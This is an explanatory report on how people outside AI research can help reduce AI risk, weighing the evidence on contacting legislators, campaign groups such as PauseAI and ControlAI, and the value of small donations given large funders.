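# How people who are not researchers can help reduce AI risk: conversations, donations and contacting representatives

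## What non-researchers are asked to do, and the case for and against it

AI risk here means the risk that advanced artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe, up to human extinction, because people lose control of it or misuse it. Much of the worry concerns superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* traces the concern from Stephen Hawking's warnings in 2014 to spring 2023, when hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

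Most advice on reducing AI risk is career advice. People in the field tend to see two main jobs, technical research on making AI systems safe and policy work on the rules for the companies that build them, and both take years of training. The front page of the directory AISafety.com, *Find your place in the AI safety ecosystem*, for example, offers courses, job listings, communities and sources of funding. Little of that helps a nurse or a shopkeeper who has a free hour and doesn't want to change jobs.

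Five organisations offer non-researchers ways to help. Specialists and volunteers run AISafety.info, a question-and-answer site with a list of suggestions titled *What are some simple things I can do to contribute*. AISafety.com publishes a *Donation guide* as well as its directory. According to its *About us* page, it has 1.25 salaried employees, more than thirty volunteers and about $100,000 a year from a single grantmaker. PauseAI, a federation of volunteer groups that began in 2023, campaigns for a pause in the development of advanced general-purpose AI under a binding international treaty. ControlAI wants a global prohibition on superintelligence. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) is mainly a research nonprofit, but it also runs a page for writing to legislators, *Take Action on AI*.

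### The requests, by time and money

The shortest requests are on ControlAI's *How You Can Help* page, where a visitor can email, write to or call an elected representative in one to three minutes. ControlAI also recommends Microcommit to anyone with five minutes a week for a small, chosen task. PauseAI has its own Microcommit page, also weekly and under five minutes, and puts it first in *Get Involved*, a list ordered from "I have 5 minutes" to "I want to go all in".

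| Adviser | Minutes | An hour or more | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Microcommit; petitions; following its accounts | An email to a representative; a talk with a friend or colleague; then phone calls to legislators' offices, or a protest | A gift to PauseAI, or its merchandise |
| ControlAI | A message or call to a lawmaker; MicroCommit | Conversations; approaches to committee members, their staff and journalists; a local chapter | None in its longer list of actions |
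| CAIS | A two-step message to federal and state representatives | Reading about the risks | A gift to CAIS |
| AISafety.info | A separate list of "bite-sized" suggestions | A course or book; a local group; a letter to local politicians; a protest group | Any sum, most simply to a fund |
| AISafety.com | A gift to a fund | Courses and communities; a donor's own search for projects | From $1 |

The lists overlap a good deal, but their order differs. AISafety.info starts with learning, then joining a community, and puts donations, politicians and protest last. Its separate *Volunteer* page asks for skills such as coding, communications and project management. PauseAI's list starts with joining the organization. In an older list, *Take action*, PauseAI calls emails to politicians "completely overpowered". Contrary to the usual career advice, it also tells newcomers to alignment research (the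 work of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend) to consider advocacy instead, unless they are extremely skilled.

The messages differ too, so a legislator's office could hear four different demands from four worried people. A PauseAI supporter asks for a treaty. A ControlAI supporter asks for a ban on superintelligence but not, if they follow the organisation's line, for a moratorium on data centres, which ControlAI declines to support. CAIS words its request as "responsible AI development and regulation", which commits the sender to much less. By the autumn of 2026 the request had also spread beyond the specialist groups. *Demand Federal Regulation of AI*, on 5 Calls, a general American site for phoning Congress, combined jobs, electricity prices, bioweapons and the threat to humanity in its case for calling.

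ControlAI's advice is somewhat inconsistent about how much effort people should make. Its quick tools rely on ready-made text, but in *Ways to take action* the organisation tells constituents (people who live in the area a politician represents) to name a specific concern, refer to a bill or a coming vote, tell a personal story and follow up, which takes about an evening.

AISafety.com advises donors with up to $1,000 and less than an hour to give to a fund, whose grantmakers choose the projects, or to enter a donor lottery, which offers a chance to direct a much larger sum. AISafety.info, in *Donate*, calls even "$10 extra a month" useful and recommends the Long-Term Future Fund. The campaigners PauseAI and CAIS instead ask for donations to their own organizations. CAIS, in *Help us mitigate AI risks*, asks for money to support its research, training and advocacy.

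### The case for acting

PauseAI's older list begins with the claim that few people are aware of AI risk, and that a reader who is aware therefore matters more than they think. The claim about public awareness is now out of date. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, 73% of respondents were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern among American liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while concern among conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

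ControlAI says that most politicians do not know of the extinction risk from AI, and that each call or letter changes that. This claim has become harder to make about the US Congress. In September 2026 a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Within days, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quoted a House Democrat who wanted Congress to act "with urgency".

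Campaigners report that many people worry about AI but very few tell their representatives. Da Rui and Fournes (2026), in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, base PauseAI's whole strategy on this gap. They ask the reader to imagine a member of the European Parliament who hears an excellent briefing on AI risk, more or less believes it, and does nothing. Acting would use up political capital and start a fight with an industry her government is trying to attract, and no voter has written to her about it. Six months of letters might move her where a better briefing would not, because they would make it less politically risky for her to agree. On this account, the letters don't need to be eloquent, because politicians use them to judge how many people care and how strongly, and get the arguments from experts.

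Da Rui and Fournes, who is PauseAI's chief executive, add a real case to the imagined one. At their Brussels conference in February 2026, the MEP Saskia Bricmont agreed with them but asked for more public support. In the comments below the essay, an Australian volunteer recalls a politician's staffer saying that no constituent had ever raised AI. Both stories fit the theory, but they come from campaigners, in a post that asks for funding, and neither shows what the politician would have done if many constituents had written in.

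Supporters also argue that small acts add up. PauseAI says so to people with five minutes to spare, and AISafety.com tells people with a few dollars that "every bit counts". The remaining argument is about fairness. If AI threatens everyone, then everyone has a stake in it and some claim to a say, whether or not they can write code. Da Rui and Fournes object that the leading companies are racing ahead without democratic consent. But a person can agree that the public is entitled to a say and still doubt that sending an email has any effect.

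A useful way to address the doubt is to consider marginal value, the difference that one more email, dollar or conversation makes given what others already do. It can be high because others do so little. A founding director of PauseAI Australia, a maths teacher with no political connections, commented under the essay that fifty people close to politicians would do far better than he could. But in Australia, he said, those people do not seem to be talking to politicians about AI, so his efforts are better than nothing.

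### The case for doubt

A few companies build the most advanced AI, and a few governments could stop them. If they decide the outcome, a letter to a backbencher in Tasmania is unlikely to affect it. The events of September 2026 lend this some support, since it was a warning from inside a leading company that alarmed Congress. Coxon was a junior employee whose influence came from having worked there rather than from rank, and most constituents have no such experience. Da Rui and Fournes themselves mention that countries agreed on a moratorium on human cloning without strong public pressure for it. They answer that the commercial and military incentives behind AI are so much stronger that a counterweight is necessary this time.

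Critics challenged Fournes with the example of an executive ban that had no movement behind it. In his comments alongside *Crunch Time is Now. Drop Everything*, he grants that it is too strong to claim policymakers never move without public pressure, and that a push at the top achieves more than one lower down. But he argues that the top is hard to steer, that industry has already spent heavily on steering it, and that one executive can reverse another's overnight decision. The neglected middle and bottom may therefore still be the better place for someone with no access. That is a plausible argument for a large organised movement, but it doesn't establish how much one extra email adds to such a movement.

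A second doubt is that most people's contributions may add little. In research, a few people produce most of what matters. Advocacy may well be similar, since one adviser whom a minister trusts could have more influence than ten thousand signatures. Even within the movement, some groups have drawn back from mass persuasion. In *One year of PauseAI UK*, PauseAI's British branch does not regard convincing more of the public as its comparative advantage, partly because other organisations already spend heavily on it and partly because it expects AI progress itself to bring in most new supporters. If that happens, many of the people a supporter might persuade in conversation would have been convinced anyway.

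These actions may also displace others. Someone who signs a petition may feel they have done their duty and never do anything harder, and money given to campaigns might otherwise have paid for research. Da Rui and Fournes list this "crowding out" among the ways their own project could fail. They admit that it is hard to observe, because nobody sees what the same people and money would otherwise have done, so they watch for indirect signs, such as whether their donors would have given to other valuable work. PauseAI intends its lists to have the opposite effect, with each small act as a step towards a bigger one. Sometimes, however, the displacement is deliberate. After Coxon's resignation, Fournes urged people who work in AI safety to drop everything for some days and focus on policymakers and the press. Displacement hardly matters for a nurse with five spare minutes, but a researcher who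 follows this advice gives up research time on the bet that outreach will do more good.

Some doubters fear that campaigning could backfire. In a comment on the PauseAI essay, TsviBT relays an argument from a private group chat that amateurs who gather a large mass of political will are likely to lose control of it to more skilled operators. The argument cites the US Interstate Commerce Commission, which was meant to protect the public from the railroads but which the railroads may have ended up using against their competitors. AI companies might likewise win an exemption for their own "safety research" while a treaty shuts out everyone else. TsviBT does not think this outweighs the case for a global stop, and Fournes answers that a movement built around one precise demand is harder to capture. But the Australian director estimates that about half the people who join are much less interested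 in extinction than in other grievances about AI, which suggests that many members are less committed to the demand than the movement's leaflets imply.

All of these objections grant that the danger is real, but other critics do not accept this, or do not accept the campaigners' account of the danger. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) treats AI as a technology like electricity or the internet, possibly transformative but not a separate species with a will of its own. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), which sets out their current position, argues that the pace at which AI transforms society depends less on the progress of the models than on how slowly people and organisations change. They want a broad set of defences centred on resilience, which is society's ability to absorb harm and recover. They fault some of the industry's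 fiercest critics for sharing its belief in an all-powerful superintelligence and therefore relying almost entirely on slowing the models down. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, by their opponent oliviahelens, reports that the original argument also warns that drastic measures designed for uncontrollable superintelligence will make things worse if AI turns out to be normal.

Ball (2026), in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, goes further and says the AI industry has imposed the extinction story on public debate. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, repeats the scepticism about such scenarios that he first published in 2018. He is arguing against the blogger Scott Alexander, who has put the chance of extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three. If Ball is right, a constituent who writes to warn of extinction is spreading the industry's myth. Someone persuaded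 by Kapoor and his colleagues could still write to a legislator, but would ask for stronger institutions rather than a ban.

### What would settle it

To the doubt about uneven contributions there is a fairly good reply, which is that it compares the wrong things. Suppose a minister's adviser does ten thousand times as much good in an hour as a person who emails a representative. The ratio is invented, but no ratio would tell the second person whether the email was worth sending. An act is worth its cost when

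*p* × *V* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance that the act changes the outcome, *V* is the value of that change, and *c* is the cost, including whatever else the time or money would have done. Other people's larger contributions do not appear in the formula, except where they alter *p* or *V*.

When *V* is human survival, the formula justifies almost any act. If a better policy were worth a billion hours of human life, an hour's work would be worthwhile at any chance of success above one in a billion, and nobody can tell one in a billion from zero by thinking about it. The act may also make the outcome worse, in which case a large *V* counts against it. The value of *c* is never quite zero, because the same hour could go to another act with a better chance. So the reply shows that a small contribution can be worth making, but not that any of these particular ones is.

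The case for and against these actions depends on whether a message from a constituent influences a legislator, whether a small donation increases total funding for the work it supports (a larger funder may give less in response), and whether a conversation about AI risk has any effect afterward.

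## Does contacting an elected representative change anything?

### What an office does with a message

An email to a member of the US Congress usually goes to a junior staffer. The staffer checks that the sender is a constituent, because offices give little weight to anyone else, then files the message by what it asks for and adds it to a count. About two-thirds of offices turn the counts into a weekly report, which often covers only the subjects that drew the most mail. Staffers occasionally pass a moving letter up to the member, but most letters are only counted.

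To suit that routine, a useful message gives the sender's address, makes one request, names the bill and arrives well before the vote, ideally while the member is undecided. The sender's own words matter mainly for the small chance that the letter is passed on. Advisers disagree about what those words should be. John Cluverius, a political scientist quoted in Public Affairs Council's *High-Volume Messaging ‘No Longer Works’*, says explaining policy to legislators is a bad idea because they have experts for that and want to know how a policy affects the writer's life. Magee (2020), in *Experiments in Advocacy*, a review of field experiments for campaigners, recommends citing academic sources. Cluverius's advice is hard to follow for someone worried about extinction, because they have not yet been harmed.

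Neblo (2025) told Congress in *The Future of Constituent Engagement* that 22% of 1,001 American adults surveyed said they had contacted their member in the past year, but that the true share is probably only about one in seven because people exaggerate their civic activity. Even that is enough to overwhelm congressional staff. State legislators get less mail but also have less help with it. Only 26 states give them year-round personal staff, according to *Writing to Legislators*, a guide from the food-allergy charity FARE.

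A warm reply from a representative is weak evidence that a letter changed anything. In an experiment that Magee describes, Christian Grose and colleagues sent all 100 US senators letters both for and against immigration. Eighty-six senators answered at least one. They were nearly twice as likely to mention something they had done for immigrants when the writer favoured immigration.

### Two experiments on votes

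To find out whether messages change votes, researchers need to choose at random which legislators receive them. Daniel Bergan of Michigan State University has done this twice.

The first experiment, published in 2009, covered 120 of New Hampshire's more than 400 legislators. Bergan assigned some of them to receive emails from supporters of a coalition campaigning for smoke-free workplaces, and the coalition's software sent the emails only to those legislators. Bergan then compared the two groups on two pivotal votes. According to *Writing Your Representatives*, an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do good cost-effectively, about three emails per targeted legislator raised support by 20 percentage points.

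A New Hampshire representative has only about 3,000 constituents, so three emails amount to one for every thousand people. The same rate in a US House district of some 760,000 people would take 760 emails.

The sample is also small enough to make the 20 points very uncertain. If there were 60 legislators in each group and the votes were close to evenly split, the standard error of the difference would be about

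√(0.5 × 0.5 × (1/60 + 1/60)) ≈ 0.09,

or 9 percentage points. The true effect could then plausibly lie anywhere from 2 to 38 points. This is a rough calculation from the sample size, not Bergan's own interval, and adjusting for party or past votes would narrow it. The emails probably helped, but nobody should lean on the exact figure.

The second experiment, reported in Bergan and Cole's *Call Your Legislator* (2014), covered all 148 Michigan legislators in 2011. The researchers worked with a health group that wanted a law requiring schools to adopt anti-bullying policies. A consulting firm phoned constituents, read them a short description of the bill and connected those who agreed to voice support directly to their legislator's office. The researchers aimed for 22, 33 or 65 calls to each targeted legislator over two weeks, and none to the control group. On the final vote, targeted legislators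 were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill than the control group.

The study can rule out several other explanations, because the groups were similar beforehand in party, voting record and committee membership, and there was little other campaigning on the bill. The calls worked about equally well on different kinds of legislator. Of ten characteristics the researchers checked, only party seemed to matter, and that difference was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for the number of checks.

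Legislators with a target of 65 calls moved slightly less than those with lower targets, though the experiment was too small to tell the three groups apart. Bergan suggests that state legislators hear from constituents so rarely on most issues that a few calls are enough to influence them. If so, a sixtieth call about a neglected bill adds almost nothing to the large effect of the first few.

Bergan also warns that the effect would presumably be smaller on issues with more publicity and firmer party lines. Anti-bullying law had little of either, although some Republicans opposed the bill as a way of promoting gay rights. AI was probably in a similar position a few years ago, but it is now prominent, to judge by the polls and the alarm in Congress in September 2026. It is less clear whether AI is polarised. American liberals have become more worried about extinction than conservatives, but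 García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, found that party made little difference to meetings with UK parliamentarians on ControlAI's behalf. The same post describes technology companies and investors putting up to $200 million into two new political action committees before the 2026 US midterms. With that much money on one side, three emails are likely to matter less to a legislator. An effect of 12 points is therefore probably too optimistic for a major federal AI bill, but the effect on an obscure amendment or a state bill may still resemble the one in Michigan.

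### When legislators don't listen

Other experiments have had less encouraging results. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four experiments in two state legislatures, which found no sign that lobbyists changed legislators' public positions. In the first, a disabled veteran who had once been a legislative intern briefed legislators in person on veterans' bills. The legislators briefed cosponsored 13.5% of the bills, compared with 16.3% in the control group. When a nonpartisan legislative staffer gave the same briefing, the figure was 26.7%, but much of that gap came from chance differences in the bills assigned, and the adjusted gain was about 4 percentage points.

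In the other three experiments, lobbyists for colleges emailed legislators and asked for supportive tweets. No more than 3.4% of any group tweeted, and in one experiment nobody did. In two of the experiments, the lobbyists also sent the request to the control group, so those experiments tested only whether adding a page of research made the request more persuasive.

All four concern a lobbyist's expertise, whereas a constituent mostly offers evidence of what a voter wants, so they don't contradict Bergan. They suggest that legislators care who is speaking. That fits an experiment by Yan (2020), cited by Camp and colleagues, which found no effect from a call by an interest group's staffer but some evidence of an effect from constituents' calls.

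In *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, Kalla and Porter (2020) invited 2,346 sitting legislators to look at an online dashboard of their constituents' opinions. Despite much prompting, only 11% looked in the first study and 2.3% in the second, and those who looked were no better afterwards at judging what their constituents thought. If legislators ignore good data on the whole electorate, it is surprising that they would respond to three emails.

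In New Mexico, however, Butler and Nickerson found that legislators changed their votes after receiving reports of their constituents' preferences. In *Information Spillovers*, Coppock (2014) re-examined that experiment because the original analysis had not accounted for legislators sharing the reports with one another. Delivery may partly explain the difference, since a legislator has to open a dashboard, while a ringing phone interrupts the office. A call also shows that at least one voter cares enough to act, which a poll average doesn't.

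### Form letters, fake letters and trust

Congressional staff say they prefer personal letters to form letters, which are messages that a campaign group writes and the sender only signs. In a 2011 survey by the Congressional Management Foundation, summarised in *Writing Your Representatives*, senior staff ranked visits from constituents first, then individual messages, then lobbyists, and form letters last. Most still gave form letters "some influence". Emails, letters and calls were rated about the same.

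These answers may overstate constituents' influence, since staff have an obvious reason to say that voters matter more than lobbyists. Lobbyists report hearing the opposite from policymakers. Magee also describes a direct test of access, in which Joshua Kalla and David Broockman had an advocacy group ask 191 congressional offices for meetings and varied whether the request described the visitors as local constituents or local campaign donors. Senior policymakers made themselves available to the donors three to four times more often.

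Neither of Bergan's experiments compared form letters with personal ones. *Writing Your Representatives* says the New Hampshire emails were probably mostly form letters. If so, the larger of the two effects came from the kind of message that staff rate lowest. It also estimates that a form letter takes about a tenth as long as a personal one. Form letters are therefore a better use of time if each has more than a tenth of the effect of a personal letter, but no one has measured whether they do.

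Too many form letters may do harm. In *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* (2017), Cluverius surveyed state legislators and found that the volume of messages had no effect on their responses to prominent issues and a negative effect on obscure ones. Cluverius argues that a large volume of mail once showed that many people cared, because each letter took effort. Now that sending one more email takes almost no effort, legislators have to decide whether to trust it. This doesn't quite conflict with the Michigan result, where real voters spoke on the phone and extra calls had no effect either way. But the study surveyed legislators' reactions rather than recording their votes, so it deserves less weight than the experiments.

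Personal additions don't always help. *The Case Against Mass E-mails* examined the 1,000 longest messages that supporters of the campaign group MoveOn had modified before sending them to the US Environmental Protection Agency about a 2004 rule on mercury. Only a tiny portion contained potentially relevant new information. This finding only partly applies to legislators, because an agency drafting a rule needs facts more than a legislator counting voters does. In New Hampshire, where Bergan's emails had worked well, Citizens Count's *Want to influence votes in the NH House?* finds that opinions registered through the legislature's online form may have little impact on votes. Citizens Count staff have heard legislators say that their colleagues disregard these opinions.

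Fake messages damage trust in real ones and can hurt the cause they promote. Finney, a producer at Idaho Public Television, reported that several Idaho lawmakers had received emails calling for repeal of the state's grocery tax, signed with the names and addresses of real constituents. The lawmakers recognised some of the names as friends and neighbours, who denied sending anything when asked. The lawmakers traced the emails to American Action Fund, a political action committee, whose field manager accused the lawmakers in a fundraising message of treating voters' wishes as spam. State senator Camille Blaylock supported the repeal but told colleagues that the emails made her hesitate to back it that year.

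AI makes it harder to tell whether a constituent put effort into a letter, because a language model can write ten thousand letters that all differ and all include a plausible personal story. A staffer who suspects this will probably look for signs that are harder to fake, such as an address they can verify, a live phone call or a visit. They may also suspect a sincere letter that a constituent tidied up with a chatbot.

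### The record of the AI campaigns

Andrea (2026), writing for ControlAI, reports that by January 2026 more than 30,000 people had used the organisation's tools to send over 160,000 messages to US and UK lawmakers, or about five messages per person. ControlAI now reports more than 195,000 messages.

Most such messages would not be written if a campaign didn't ask for them. *How non-partisan campaigns can rally the troops* (Baron, Foos and colleagues) reports a 2019 experiment on 119,362 supporters of a second Brexit referendum. The campaign emailed four groups of supporters asking them to write to their MP, and did not email a fifth group. Within a week, 3,373 people in the four groups had written, compared with 29 in the fifth. If the groups were equal in size, that is about 3.5% compared with 0.1%. Adding urgency or the MP's position on Brexit to the request made no difference overall.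 The study did not track what the MPs did.

The best evidence on what messages to representatives about AI achieve comes from Britain, where ControlAI asks parliamentarians to sign a statement that recognises the extinction risk from AI and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. lgonza and a co-author assessed this campaign in 2026. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found. ControlAI also supplied data and commented on their draft. They declare the conflict of interest, but nobody independent has checked their conclusions.

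The assessors count 125 signatories by May 2026, 93 of them at Westminster and the rest in the devolved legislatures. About three full-time staff had held more than 160 meetings, and roughly half of the politicians they met who were not already supporters then signed. ControlAI's UK subscribers had sent over 10,000 emails, which the assessors estimate directly brought in 5 to 10 signatories, or 4% to 8% of the total. On that estimate, staff briefings account for most of the rest.

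The direct count may understate the emails' effect. García Martínez recalls that support grew slowly until about 40 or 50 parliamentarians had signed, then faster. Constituents' emails made the issue more prominent for MPs at that stage. But signatories had also begun introducing colleagues, and harms such as sexualised deepfakes were in the news, so nobody can tell how much each factor contributed.

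The assessors compare this with an older British campaign, Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, which relied far more on letters. From 2005 onwards, about 200,000 people wrote to their MPs and 412 MPs signed a motion for a climate law, or about one MP for every 485 people who wrote. Parliament passed the law in 2008. But signing such a motion commits an MP to very little, and the campaign also had the support of a coalition of over a hundred organisations and an issue that most MPs already accepted.

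ControlAI's signatories have also taken some action in Parliament. There have been two debates in the House of Lords, and in March 2026 a cross-party group of MPs proposed amending a cybersecurity bill to let a minister order data centres or AI systems to be shut down in an emergency. By May the Commons had not yet considered the amendment.

In the United States, ControlAI's messages have urged support for legislation against superintelligence without naming a bill, so staffers have no bill number to file them under. Constituents who want a ban can now cite the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. Reason magazine reported in November that the bill, which has not become law, would also pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence.

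Campaigners can point to one large victory in Congress, but the final vote doesn't show whether calls to senators helped. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. PauseAI's American branch, among others, had asked supporters to object, but Republican governors and state attorneys general of both parties had objected too. And since 99 senators voted the same way, comparing those who received calls with those who didn't wouldn't reveal whether the calls mattered. Calls may have helped earlier, while senators were still making up their minds.

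### What one email is worth

In the British campaign, ten thousand emails produced 5 to 10 signatories, or one per 1,000 to 2,000 emails. At one to three minutes per email, each signatory took between 17 and 100 hours of volunteers' time. ControlAI's three staff spent about 48 working months on the other 115 to 120, or roughly 65 hours per signatory. By this measure, the emails were not obviously a worse use of time than the briefings, even though they produced far fewer signatories. The comparison leaves out the resources used to build the mailing list, and some of the emails may have worked only because a briefing followed. These figures are also averages, so an additional email may have more or less effect.

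For the US Congress, the only evidence is a model in *Writing Your Representatives*. It multiplies the shift in votes per message, the number of legislators and the chance that each one-point shift changes the result. The shift per message comes from Bergan's experiments, reduced for caution, and the chance of changing the result comes from records of past votes in Congress. The median estimate for changing one outcome is 17,000 messages in the Michigan legislature and 2.2 million in Congress, where the 90% interval is 810,000 to 17 million. The mean for Congress is 1.9 million, so 19,000 messages have a 1% chance of changing an outcome.

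Going from Michigan to Congress multiplies the number of messages by about 130, mostly because of the difference in population. The rest is a factor of two, because Congress probably gets more messages per person and more lobbying of other kinds. No experiment supports that factor, and because the model multiplies its inputs, any error in it changes the answer by the same proportion.

| Assumption | Chance that 19,000 messages change a vote in Congress |
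|---|---|
| As published | 1% |
| Favourable end of the 90% interval | 2.3% |
| Unfavourable end of the 90% interval | 0.1% |
| Factor for Congress of 10 instead of 2 | 0.2% |
| A tenth of the assumed effect per message | 0.1% |

The model also gives every message the same weight, which is hard to reconcile with the Michigan result, where 65 calls had no more effect than 22. If only the first few messages to an office count, 19,000 messages could do better than 1% if they were spread thinly over offices that had received none about AI, and much worse if they went to offices that had already received many.

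*Writing Your Representatives* estimates that changing a federal vote has a median cost of $58 million, nearly all of it the value of volunteers' time, at about $26 per personally written letter. It judges that a federal version of California's SB 53, which makes large AI developers publish their safety plans, would probably be worth that much. The estimate assumes that the bill reaches a vote and that the vote is close enough for a small shift to matter. A letter about a bill stuck in committee has to help in some other way, such as by winning a cosponsor, and the model does not quantify that effect.

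## Does a small donation add anything?

An email to a legislator has some value because a particular voter sent it, but a dollar is worth the same whoever gives it. A person with $100 to spare is therefore in effect competing with people who have billions.

### Where $100 can go

The easiest way to give is through a fund. AISafety.info usually recommends the Long-Term Future Fund, but an older answer on the same site, *How can I provide significant financial support to AI alignment?*, suggests the AI Risk Mitigation Fund to anyone who wants to choose quickly. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, runs the similar Emerging Challenges Fund. Lists like these go out of date, and the older answer still includes Lightspeed Grants, a scheme from 2023. Before giving to any fund, a donor should check that it has made grants in the past year.

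AISafety.com also suggests donor lotteries for busy donors. Someone who puts $1,000 into a $100,000 pot has a 1% chance of deciding where all of it goes. On average, they still direct $1,000, but only the winner has to research the options, and $100,000 is enough to justify doing that research carefully.

A donor can also pick an organisation. AISafety.info says donors do this less often with larger ones, because grantmakers already know them well. Some organisations don't want small donations. ControlAI told donors who asked this year that it was accepting only donations of $100,000 or more.

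A small donation seems to add the most when it funds a single project. On Manifund, a donation platform, people post projects and donors can fund them directly or back a "regranter", who spends other people's money on projects they know about. AISafety.info's view is that direct gifts to individuals and small groups, such as a plane ticket to a conference, have the most potential. *How can I provide significant financial support to AI alignment?* explains that large funders cover small grants poorly because their staff have too little time to assess them. But the advice to give directly assumes that the donor knows people in the field and can judge their work, which is usually not true of a nurse or a shopkeeper.

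The remaining routes are campaign groups such as PauseAI and, for citizens and permanent residents of the United States, candidates for office.

### When a gift replaces someone else's money

A few funders supply most of the money for AI safety. The largest is Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, which mainly gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. If a charity needs $1 million and Coefficient Giving plans to cover whatever others don't, each dollar from a small donor lets Coefficient Giving give the charity a dollar less. Donors call this funging. Part of the small gift in effect funds whatever the larger funder spends the saved money on.

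Suppose the large funder gives 80 cents less for each dollar that the charity receives from elsewhere. A $100 gift then leaves the charity $20 better off and frees $80 for the funder's next choice. If a dollar does *r* times as much good at that next choice as at the charity, the gift does as much good as

$20 + $80 × *r*

would do at the charity with no funging. When the next choice is just as good, nothing is lost. When it is half as good, the $100 is worth $60, and when it is useless, $20.

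So a donor who trusts the large funder's judgement has little reason to worry about funging. If the donor thinks that judgement is poor, most of the gift's effect could be lost, but such a donor will probably choose a charity that the funder doesn't support, where there is no grant to cut. For example, someone might back PauseAI because the big foundations won't.

The 80 cents is an invented figure, and the real one surely varies between charities. No foundation will notice a single $100 gift, but it will look at the charity's budget, where a thousand such gifts add $100,000.

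Funging can also leave good work unfunded. If two donors like a project and each hopes the other will pay, both may hold back. *How can I provide significant financial support to AI alignment?* calls this problem "donor chicken". Matching is one way around it. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another large funder, offered to match up to $1.3 million in gifts to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues for an international halt to superintelligence. With a match like this, a $100 gift brings in another $100, unless other donors would have used up the match anyway.

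### The reply from inside a large funder

In late 2024 a member of Open Philanthropy's AI governance team, writing in a personal capacity, disputed the idea that small donations only replace money that large funders would otherwise give. Several colleagues had argued with him about this. He said some organisations are healthier when many people fund them, because they depend less on one foundation's approval. Others need money sooner than a foundation can assess them, for example for an event next month or to support someone changing careers. The law also limits the size of some gifts, especially in politics. Finally, large funders have decided to stay out of some areas altogether. When asked which, he mentioned certain kinds of policy advocacy and research on whether AI systems could deserve moral consideration.

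His argument is strongest for people who work on AI risk, as he partly conceded. They hear about urgent projects before the foundations do, and they can tell a good one from a bad one. He suggested that everyone else give to a fund or to Epoch, a research group that tracks trends in AI, where small gifts would pay for short reports. He was saving for a five-figure donation in a later year.

He describes places where small gifts could matter but doesn't show that they have. History gives his view some support. Before 2010, few rich people cared about AI risk, and small donors provided a substantial share of the budget of the Singularity Institute (later MIRI). Its writing and meetings persuaded many people to work on the problem. But a donor in 2005 could hardly have known that they would, and most people have forgotten the organisations from that time that achieved nothing.

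### Capped gifts to candidates

Under US law, one person could give a candidate for Congress at most $3,500 directly per election in the 2025–26 cycle, with the primary and the general election counted separately. A billionaire could therefore give a candidate only 35 times as much in a primary as someone who gave $100. One person could give at most $5,000 a year to an ordinary political action committee (PAC), which passes money to candidates. A staff member at Americans for Responsible Innovation, a well-funded group that lobbies for AI safeguards, told one prospective donor that its PAC depends on small donors because of this cap.

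Super PACs weaken the effect of the caps because they may raise and spend unlimited sums on advertising, as long as they don't coordinate with the candidate. A dollar is still more useful to the campaign itself, since the campaign controls its own message and broadcasters must sell the campaign airtime at their lowest rates shortly before an election.

The best-known test in AI policy was the Democratic primary in a Manhattan district in June 2026. Alex Bores, a state legislator who had sponsored New York's AI safety law, was running for Congress. Leading the Future, a super PAC backed by OpenAI investors, set out to stop him. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reports that groups with some funding from Anthropic spent more than $10 million to help Bores, and that the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen, an investor in Anthropic,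 pledged another $3.5 million. A $100 gift to Bores was 1/35 of the legal limit on a direct gift, but 1/35,000 of Larsen's pledge.

Bores lost to Micah Lasher despite more than $10 million of outside help. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, put the spending against Bores at $8.2 million and doubt that it achieved much, because Lasher has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. That may reassure Bores's donors, but it also means that their money may not have been needed. One race can't show how much difference an extra $100 makes.

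### How much money there is now

The largest grants go to research. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. In 2025 Coefficient Giving also gave nearly $40 million to MATS, a fellowship that trains safety researchers, and several funders together gave more than $30 million to the research nonprofit FAR.AI. These grants add up to almost half of the $220 million that the major grantmakers were expected to spend on all long-term and catastrophic risks during the 2022 boom, though they may cover several years. A $100 donation is about 0.0003% of Redwood's grant, but 0.1% of the annual budget of a small organization like AISafety.com.

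Much more may be coming. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, for all causes, if Anthropic and OpenAI both sell shares to the public. Anthropic did so on November 19, 2026, and Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, sets out what it has promised:

| Source | Size | When it can move |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | About $74 billion at the price on November 23 | No timetable |
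| Shares pledged by employees, plus the company's match | About $23 billion plus $53 billion, at $95 a share | After a lockup of up to 180 days |
| The seven founders' pledges | $112 billion at the offer price | After up to a year for most shares; the pledges are not binding |

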